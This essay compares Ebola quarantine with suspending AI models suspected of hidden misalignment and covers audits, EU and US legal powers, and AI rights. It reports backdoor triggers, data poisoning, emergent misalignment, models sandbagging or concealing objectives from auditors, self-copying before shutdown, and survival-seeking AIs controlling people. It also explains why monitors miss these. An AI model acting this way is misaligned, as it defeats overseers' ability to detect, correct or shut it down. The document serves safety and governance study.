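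Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

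Gibberish output is easy to measure and not very dangerous, but the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests. Those examples taught the model to comply whenever the trigger was present. The largest models in the study were small by current standards, so it does not show how many planted documents it would take to compromise a leading model.

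Ordinary use has almost no chance of revealing a backdoor triggered by a specific phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88 percent, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the problem.

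Exposure is hard to define because so few documents are needed to poison a model. Anyone can publish 250 pages on the web, so someone has had the opportunity to poison nearly every large model. A regulator that counted this opportunity as exposure would be doing what Connecticut did in 2014, when it treated a stay in Liberia as grounds for confinement. The 1895 ruling on Brooklyn's deliverymen required proof of actual exposure. For a model, that proof might be known poisoned documents in its training data. Their number would matter, since 100 documents had no effect where 250 did.

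### Narrow training that spreads

In the third kind of exposure, the harmful material is easy to see, but it also affects the model's behavior on other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

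Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known result, a misalignment rate of 20 percent, came from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterward for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. One opening was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

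GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 open models, only two did so in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Two in 12 is about 17 percent, nearly three times the infection rate among the Kenyan Ebola contacts, but all of these models had deliberately been given a heavy dose.

Other training data may be more potent. Askin and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice instead of bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on seemingly minor features of the data. Most of the apparent, near-immediate improvement in a misaligned model after a few good examples was an artifact of answer length. No single infection rate applies to models with this history, so a regulator would need to know what the data contained and how long the training ran.

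### What audits find

The value of an audit for hidden misalignment, like that of a blood test, depends on how many affected models it detects and how many harmless ones it flags. In an early blind audit, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) notes that the model in that exercise was certain to be misaligned. The result therefore cannot show how often the same teams would have flagged a harmless model.

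AuditBench has the same limitation on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which their makers trained them not to admit. An AI investigator questions each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary questioning, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0 percent, but on the hardest group of models no tool added more than about two percentage points.

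Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors. It scored 59 percent on AuditBench. On a replica of the model from the 2025 audit, it revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviors but never the objective behind them.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise that included harmless models, reported in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the second team flagged one of them and all three harmless models, and cleared the other. Even after it was allowed to train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly. The adapter later did somewhat better on the two models that hid their abilities. Of its answers about them,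 33.0 percent described hidden abilities, against 15.8 percent for comparable models without that behavior.

Egler and colleagues built the test most relevant to exposure. Their AI auditor examined models with all three kinds of suspect history, models from several other attacks, and five harmless models. It could read the training data and compare each model with its version before fine-tuning.

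Microsoft's backdoor scanner, a narrower tool, looks for trigger phrases that a model has memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results for backdoors that always produce the same output.

| Test | Affected models | Detected | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for a hidden objective (2025) | 1 | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
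| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | In 58.0% of runs | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 8 | In 56.2% of audits | In 1% of audits |
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 41 | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

The scanner has the best record, but that record covers only one kind of problem in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the monitored travelers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 23 percent.

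Egler and colleagues' 1 percent false-alarm rate is also based on little data. They audited each of the five harmless models 20 times and got one false alarm in those 100 audits. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Newer auditors would probably detect more, but the models they have to audit have also become more capable. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as Taylor and colleagues note, so these figures may overstate how well an audit would work outside an experiment.

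### What a clean audit is worth

The updating formula for Ebola also works for audits, with the test's sensitivity in place of elapsed time, but it needs another term because audits sometimes flag harmless models. Let *p* be the chance that a model is misaligned before the audit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of harmless models that the audit wrongly flags. The chance that a model is misaligned after a clean result is:

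*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

After a flag, the chance is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 10,000 models each have a 1 percent chance of being misaligned, and 100 of them are. With Egler and colleagues' figures, an audit flags 56 of those 100 and misses 44. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless models. Of the 155 flagged models, 36 percent are misaligned, compared with about 0.4 percent of the 9,845 that pass.

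| Chance of misalignment before the audit | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (the open models trained on insecure code) | 8% | 92% |
| 10% (illustration) | 4.7% | 86% |
| 1% (illustration) | 0.4% | 36% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 0.04% | 5% |

A clean audit lowers the estimated risk of misalignment by a little more than half, about as much as nine healthy days lower the estimated risk of infection for someone exposed to Ebola. A flag is much more informative, but the resulting risk depends on the starting risk. A flagged model with a serious exposure is very likely misaligned. If the starting risk was 1 in 1,000, a flag raises it to about the Kenyan contacts' risk of infection, and most of them were never infected.

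The result is also sensitive to false alarms. Egler and colleagues' auditor could detect 60.1 percent of the affected models while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. With a starting risk of 1 percent, only 11 percent of the flagged models would then be misaligned, down from 36 percent.

Repeating the audit helps only if a second attempt might find what the first one missed. If an auditor has no means of recognizing a problem, more clean results add nothing, as with repeated Ebola tests during incubation. Egler and colleagues' auditor detected subliminal learning less often than any other attack they tried. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits by training on another model's output. For a model suspected of that exposure, the auditor's average sensitivity across attacks therefore makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is.

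The starting risks are the weakest part of the calculation. Kenya's health authorities could count the infections among their Ebola contacts, but nobody has followed a comparable group of deployed models, and the experimental rates come from models that researchers exposed on purpose. The audit's sensitivity is also uncertain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when nobody knows what share of failures an audit finds, adding those failures to the ones already known gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is.

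### No incubation period

Officials could set a 21-day limit on Ebola quarantine because they knew how long symptoms take to appear after exposure. Nobody can set a similar limit for hidden misalignment, and more data would not necessarily make one possible.

Because a backdoor responds to a phrase, a model that agrees with every suggestion after "Quartz ledger:" is as likely to do so on its thousandth day of use as on its first. A long record of good behavior is still evidence, but its value depends on how varied the model's situations have been. A year of answering questions about cooking would be very weak evidence of how the model handles a company's passwords.

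Emergent misalignment has something like an incubation period during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no measurable misalignment, but its alignment deteriorated sharply after that. Once training stops, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so a disposition absent at release will not develop by itself in the following weeks. Further training can strengthen or weaken such a disposition. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

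Each healthy day in quarantine reduces the chance that a person is infected. A suspended model does nothing, so after three weeks it is as likely to be misaligned as it was on the first day, unless someone has examined it. Judge McNulty relied on the fact that an Ebola quarantine has a natural end. A model's suspension has none, so any limit would have to be based on how long an investigation takes.

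### Harm without a warning sign

Monitoring could replace confinement for Ebola because fever usually comes well before the symptoms that spread the disease. Monitoring would also work for some misaligned models. If a model answers a question about friendship by describing a shooting, the answer is a clear warning sign, and an operator who reads it can shut the model down before it does anything worse.

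If a model has a backdoor, the first visible sign may be the harm it causes. Measurements that might reveal a problem earlier, as a temperature check can for an infection, are also unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of misaligned answers can conceal a large change in one behavior.

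A model can also behave well by luck. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in which models could weaken a control over themselves but were not forced to. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models had perfect scores because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, and they might have acted differently if they had.

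Treatment can remove the warning signs without removing the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but the misalignment that remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless-looking prompts. A model that had given alarming answers in ordinary conversation would then pass ordinary tests, and monitoring would be less useful than before the treatment.

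The case for suspending a model outright is strongest for suspected backdoors, because monitoring is least likely to help there. It is weaker for emergent misalignment that shows in the model's ordinary answers, if someone is reading them.

### One exposure, many copies

One nurse may be infected while another who works in the same Ebola ward is not. Copies of an AI model, however, have identical weights, so if one has a backdoor, all of them do.

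If 1,000 nurses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being infected, on average one of them is, and officials can isolate that nurse and let the others go home. The average is also one for 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned. Most likely no copy is misaligned, but if one is, all 1,000 are, possibly waiting for the same trigger.

A suspension has to cover every copy of the model to remove the risk, which makes it far more disruptive than quarantining one traveler. Suspending every copy may be impossible if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

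A suspect model's descendants are also exposed. Developers make specialized versions of a model and use its answers to train new ones. These models often share a base model, which is when subliminal learning works best. The equivalent of contact tracing would be a family tree showing which models descend from the suspect one or learned from it. Identical copies have any flaw the original has. The link is weaker for students, the models trained on another model's answers. Students that inherited the French-speaking backdoor answered in French to less than a quarter of the prompts that should have triggered it, while their teachers did so for more than 95 percent.

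Shared weights help investigators because evidence about one copy applies to all. An audit needs to examine only one copy, and the developer can pool the records of every copy in use. If none of a million conversations contained a harmful act, the rule of three would put the rate in similar conversations at no more than about three in a million. A person quarantined for 21 days could not supply that much evidence. Even so, the records would not show how the model responds to a trigger that no user had typed.

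### What an auditor can inspect

Doctors could not tell whether Hickox carried a few particles of virus, and they had only her account of what had happened in Sierra Leone. An auditor with the developer's cooperation can read a model's training data, examine its weights and ask it the same question thousands of times.

Access to the training data makes attacks much easier to detect. When Egler and colleagues' auditor could only question the models before and after fine-tuning, it detected 1.4 percent of the attacks at a 1 percent false alarm rate. With the training data alone it detected 23.1 percent, and with all its tools 56.2 percent. The data let it work out what to ask. In one case it learned a secret code from the training examples, wrote a harmful request in that code and received a harmful answer.

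The weights can also reveal a backdoor that ordinary questions would miss. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* states this finding in its title. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain marker for deployment. The method identified a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, although none of them triggered the behavior. An investigator could therefore learn roughly what to look for without seeing the model misbehave. The model would then resemble Jennie Barmore, the typhoid carrier who felt well but whose samples contained the bacteria, more than a traveler about whom nobody knew anything.

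These methods still work unevenly. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted the model, and worse than plain questioning on the hardest models.

Reading the training data also has limits, particularly for detecting subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model score a student model's predictions on the official answers to math problems. No misaligned model had written those answers, but the student still gave misaligned responses 21.8 percent of the time, about three times the original rate. An auditor could check every line of that data and find only correct mathematics. The evidence of exposure would be in a record of which model was the teacher, if the developer kept one.

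## Existing powers to suspend an AI on suspicion

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models learned from a teacher model that later proved misaligned, but audits of the student have found nothing. The 2017 federal quarantine rule would let officials confine a traveler with a comparable exposure and no symptoms. No regulator has a power designed for such a model. The existing powers come mostly from privacy and product-safety law, and most depend on a breach of a legal duty, which a suspect training history may not involve.

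The nearest precedents come from Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 before it had finished investigating either. It suspected the companies behind them of mishandling personal data and did not allege that the models had harmful goals.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on March 30, 2023, four months after the company released ChatGPT. According to Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), the regulator relied on media reports and its own check. It found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no adequate legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate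 information about people, and OpenAI did not verify users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13.

The restriction covered the data of everyone in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the service went offline there.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the board. The order would lapse unless the board ratified it within 30 days. OpenAI had 20 days to explain itself and, as a foreign company, 60 days to appeal to a court. As in a federal quarantine, the authority acted before any review, and its own officials carried out the first one.

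In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, Carlo Blengino objected that Stanzione never explained in the order why the matter was so urgent. The criticism is fair, because Stanzione listed the suspected breaches and concluded that the urgency rule applied, but most of those breaches had presumably existed since ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on April 3 and spoke to its board by video two days later. The board ratified the order on April 8 but set out terms for lifting it on April 11, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by April 30, and the block would end once it had done so. They included:

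- a public notice explaining how it used personal data in training;
- tools for objecting to that use and for correcting or deleting inaccurate data;
- a new legal basis for training on users' data;
- an age check, for which users only had to state their age.

Two further conditions, a plan for stricter age verification and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines. The 29-day block ended on April 28, after OpenAI agreed to give users more information and more rights, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

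Unlike Kaci Hickox, who could not shorten Ebola's incubation period, OpenAI could end the block by changing its practices. Such a conditional block works when the authority can state what is wrong and check that the company has fixed it. If the concern is hidden misalignment, a regulator might not be able to specify a fix, and a clean audit would be weak evidence that one had worked.

The investigation continued after the block and led to a €15 million fine in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a trial court, annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, and Ireland's had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024. The court therefore ruled that the Garante should have transferred the case. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*,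 the court relied on only this one of the ten grounds OpenAI had raised. As in the Connecticut quarantine case, a preliminary question ended the suit, so the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the 2023 block was not at issue.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored it in China, citing a possible high risk to millions of people (Garante Privacy's *IA*). QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and did not consider itself subject to the GDPR.

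The Garante found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website. On January 30, two days after its first letter, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English, no representative in the EU, and a reply that did not answer the main questions. The board made this decision itself, so the order did not have to be ratified later. DeepSeek had the same 60 days to appeal.

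The order calls the restriction "definitive", although the Garante imposed it urgently, while still investigating. The order sets no end date and, unlike the April 2023 terms for ChatGPT, lists no conditions for lifting the restriction. Madhyamam's *Italy's watchdog blocks Chinese AI DeepSeek* reports that Agostino Ghiglia, a Garante board member, said DeepSeek would stay blocked unless it complied. But the block depended largely on the company's cooperation. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the chatbot was still available on the web and to anyone who had already downloaded the app.

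A different Italian regulator, the competition authority, later investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about false answers. It closed the case after the company made binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

In both cases, most of the Garante's evidence concerned breaches anyone could see, such as a missing notice or an absent age check. In that respect the orders resemble isolation more than quarantine. But the Garante also treated DeepSeek's storage of data in China as a security breach, without identifying anyone who had misused the data. In 2014, Connecticut similarly treated a stay in Liberia as sufficient grounds for quarantine.

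The same power could be used against a misaligned model only on the grounds of a privacy breach. A backdoor that might leak users' conversations could perhaps count as a failure of data security, but one that made a model sabotage code probably would not.

### Systems that present a risk under the EU AI Act

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce product rules, including the AI Act. Under *Article 79* of the Act, an authority that has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

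That threshold is fairly low, and a record showing that a misaligned model had taught the system might meet it. But the system can stay in use during the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. If the authority finds a breach, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the restriction or ban counts as justified.

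Companies also have a right to be heard under Article 79, which comes from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. They normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible. American courts have also accepted quarantining people first and hearing them afterward.

Article 79 therefore lets authorities investigate on suspicion, but they must prove a breach before they can halt a system. Under Article 82, an authority can demand changes to a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, even if it complies with the Act, as long as an evaluation finds that it is dangerous. This is closer to quarantine, since people in quarantine have usually broken no rule, but the authority still has to establish the risk first.

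### What changed in July 2026

Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the *Article 79* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those dates, an authority can evaluate a high-risk system but has few duties to check it against.

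The amendment also changed who enforces the Act against many of the best-known chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, can perform a wide range of tasks.

The AI Office can open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". It can order access to the system, inspect the company's premises and require the company to keep its records, which would matter if the only evidence of exposure was a note naming the teacher model. Before it formally finds a breach, the office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding.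 The office can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments, or the information it supplied was wrong or incomplete.

A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, while the Garante's block on ChatGPT lasted 29 days. A national regulator can no longer act alone against a chatbot like ChatGPT over risks under the AI Act, though the Garante's powers under privacy law are separate.

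### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

The European Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk across the EU if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine.

Article 93 is the best suited of these powers to suspected misalignment. A recital in the Act's introductory text mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of powerful models. The article also requires only "concern", which is less than proof that the model is misaligned. Evidence that the teacher is misaligned, plus an evaluation showing how much damage the student could do, might be enough.

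The article requires serious concern only for requests to reduce a risk. A request to withdraw a model, the most drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission would need less evidence to remove a model from the market than to ask for better safeguards. A court would probably not accept that reading, since EU law generally requires stronger reasons for heavier burdens.

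The evaluation may also be less informative than it sounds. *Article 92* lets the European Commission investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel, and appoint outside experts. The Commission can request access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. Egler and colleagues' auditor detected far more attacks when it could read the training data than when it could only query the models. Article 92 does not mention training data by name, so the evaluation's value would depend heavily on what the Commission requested.

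The Act gives the provider the same right to be heard as under Article 79. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything, and it can end the case by making the provider's commitments binding. None of these steps has a deadline.

Members of the public have less access to this procedure. The AI Office has opened a complaints form for the systems it supervises, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the form does not accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles contain the main duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

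Even a complete withdrawal under Article 93 would not fully suspend a model, because it applies only to the European market. The developer could still run the model elsewhere or use it internally to train its successors.

### Reporting without a power to halt in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. One such incident, which closely resembles misalignment, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to halt the model,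 much as if doctors had to report cases of a disease but health officers could not isolate the patients.

New York came closer to adopting a precautionary rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and made the law more like California's. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

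President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary, so they give the government no legal power to stop a model. An auditor might discover a suspect training history, but the developer would decide what to do about it.

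The government has more freedom over the software it uses itself, because any customer can stop using a product on suspicion. In October 2026 it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems over national security concerns, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). The order did not prevent anyone outside those agencies from using DeepSeek.

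### Developers' own promises to pause

A developer can suspend its own model at any time and for any reason. Some have promised to do so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities.

Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of the policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. The new version keeps a narrower promise to delay development in some circumstances if the company believes it has a significant lead. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable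 safeguards.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who included Nobel and Turing Prize winners according to The Next Web, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change. The critics have a strong point about reliability, since a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when competition makes it hard to keep.

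Anthropic's argument has some force against pausing all development, because a rival might take the lead. It is much weaker against suspending one suspect model, because the developer could continue development and offer customers an earlier model while it investigated, though it would lose some revenue.

Even the original promise would not have covered every suspect model, because it depended mainly on capabilities. A capability test can show how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, just as a fatality rate shows how dangerous Ebola is to someone who has it. To estimate how likely the model is to be misaligned, a developer would also have to consider its training history.

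### How the triggers compare with quarantine

The table compares the federal quarantine standard with the powers over AI, using the example of a model that had a misaligned teacher but has shown no sign of misalignment.

| Power | What it requires | What it allows for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Federal quarantine rule | Specific facts showing exposure and possible infection | By analogy, immediate suspension |
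| Garante's urgent orders | Apparent breach of privacy law | Nothing, unless personal data are at risk |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Reason to suspect a risk; for a halt, a finding of non-compliance | An evaluation |
| AI Office's investigations | Reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance; for an order, a finding of non-compliance | An investigation, if the history suggests a breach |
| AI Act, Article 93 | For safeguards, serious concern after an evaluation; for withdrawal, necessity | Possibly withdrawal from the EU market |
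| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A reportable incident | No halt, and probably no report |
| Developer's own decision | Whatever the developer chooses | Immediate suspension |

European regulators can investigate an AI system on about as much suspicion as American health officials need to quarantine someone, but they generally need more to stop the system. This is understandable for ordinary products such as hiring tools, because a faulty one does its damage gradually and an authority can often fix the problem while people keep using it. But a backdoor might cause serious harm the first time someone triggers it, and an evaluation gives no protection in the meantime if the model keeps running.

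A faster procedure is possible. The Garante stopped ChatGPT first and investigated afterward, and its president's decision could stand for only 30 days without the board's approval. A similar power for suspected misalignment would need a different trigger, such as documented exposure combined with the ability to do serious harm. It would also need a firm deadline for the investigation, because a suspended model does not become safer with time.

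These laws give procedural rights only to companies and protect only the interests of users and the public. OpenAI could negotiate the terms of ChatGPT's return, and a provider facing withdrawal under Article 93 can offer to change its model instead. Neither procedure requires anyone to consider whether changing the system or shutting it down permanently would wrong it. If an AI ever had legal rights, its developer might be a poor representative, since retraining or deleting the model could be the company's quickest way to satisfy a regulator.

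## Suspending an AI that has legal rights

If a legislature or court gave an AI system a legal right to keep running, an official who suspected hidden misalignment would have to weigh that right against public safety, much as New Jersey had to weigh Kaci Hickox's liberty. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law could resolve this conflict and would usually permit the suspension. Alexander and Simon are planning for the possibility that someone builds an AI that might deserve rights. They do not recommend building one, and they do not want rights for current systems.

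Suspending an AI conflicts with its legal rights only if the AI is a "natural person", the legal category for human beings, whose basic rights the state recognizes and cannot withdraw. A corporation is also a legal person, but the state creates it and can dissolve it, so the law would already provide a way to shut down an AI with corporate status. AI is closer to gaining corporate status than natural personhood. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, while at least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

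### Switching off without deleting

Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", their counterpart to the human right to life. It would protect the AI from permanent deletion and preserve its identity over time. A kill-switch would violate this right because it destroys the system. An off-switch stops the system but keeps its weights, along with the memory and other data it needs to continue where it left off. In their view, using an off-switch restricts only the AI's liberty, a lesser right that governments already limit through quarantine, pretrial detention and psychiatric commitment.

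The argument requires the AI that resumes after a pause to be the same AI. Alexander and Simon point out that digital systems run in separate steps, so they already pause constantly, and a suspension is only a longer pause. This is convincing if the AI restarts on the same hardware with its memory intact, but less convincing if the developer keeps the weights and discards the memory.

When one person's rights endanger another's, many courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and is the least restrictive way to achieve it. Alexander and Simon compare suspending an AI to placing someone in protective custody for the safety of a group. They doubt that this test would clearly justify deleting an AI that had done nothing wrong and was only predicted to be dangerous. They think the test would allow suspension, because it protects people and harms the AI much less.

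Comparing suspension only with deletion leaves out monitoring, the alternative that mattered most in the quarantine cases. Suspension is milder than deletion, but letting an AI run under supervision, or without access to dangerous tools, is milder still. A court would have to ask why those measures would fail. That would be easier to explain for a suspected backdoor than for misalignment that shows in a model's ordinary answers.

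Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted monitoring AI, which is not itself a person, temporarily disable any AI person that meets published risk indicators. Their example of a monitor is Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. A board of humans and AI persons would then restore the disabled AI or keep it inactive, and its decision could be appealed. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous goals they noticed in themselves.

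A suspended AI cannot speak for itself, so it would choose an agent in advance, as people do in case they become incapacitated. The agent would not have the developer's conflict of interest. The board would review each suspension at regular intervals, and the government might have to show that no recent advance in alignment research could fix the AI without harming its autonomy. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion.

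The monitor would make many mistakes if it were no better than Egler and colleagues' auditor. Suppose 10 of 10,000 AI persons are misaligned. At that auditor's error rates, one round of checks would suspend five or six of those ten and about 100 harmless AIs. Repeated checks would probably cause more false alarms.

Alexander and Simon would have courts decide how much procedure to require by using the same balancing test that Judge McNulty applied in Hickox's case. A simple procedure is easier to justify if a pause does little harm to an AI, but frequent mistakes are a reason for a more careful one. Suspending the AI immediately and then holding a prompt, thorough hearing would take account of both.

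They concede that using probabilities to identify dangerous AI persons may be the most controversial part of their proposal. Their precedents include no-fly lists and *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld the detention of sex offenders judged likely to reoffend. However, the Kansas law applied to people already charged with or convicted of a sexually violent crime, so it offers little support for confining someone with a clean record.

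Their criteria for personhood create another difficulty. Besides reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps consciousness, they suggest that an AI person should have a robust inclination to act morally and be able to keep promises. An AI that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so no right would prevent its shutdown. But an AI with hidden misalignment might qualify and come under suspicion only later. If the government could then argue that the AI had never been a person, it would lose its rights just when it needed them. It would be fairer to let the AI keep its status until the case was over.

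### Bengio's warning

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who now works on AI safety, fears that rights would make a dangerous AI harder to stop. In a 2025 *Science* essay, quoted in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, he and his student Eric Elmoznino reason that an AI that wants to survive, and is intelligent enough to foresee a shutdown, has a motive to control the people who could carry it out. If AIs also had a legal right to survive, officials might have little room to shut down a whole class of systems lawfully, even when safety required it. They note that nuclear disarmament is already difficult, even though nobody thinks the bombs have rights.

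Bengio later told the *Guardian* that giving AIs rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* answers that governments can already jail people who have rights, provided they follow due process. The post on the *Science* essay similarly argues that a state may restrict the freedom of people carrying pathogens but may not kill them if a milder measure would remove the danger. The post also warns that a misaligned AI might be less willing to cooperate if people denied it any right to survive.

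The quarantine cases support these replies. Hickox had full constitutional rights, and New Jersey still confined her within hours. If anything, constitutional rights did too little to restrain officials in 2014.

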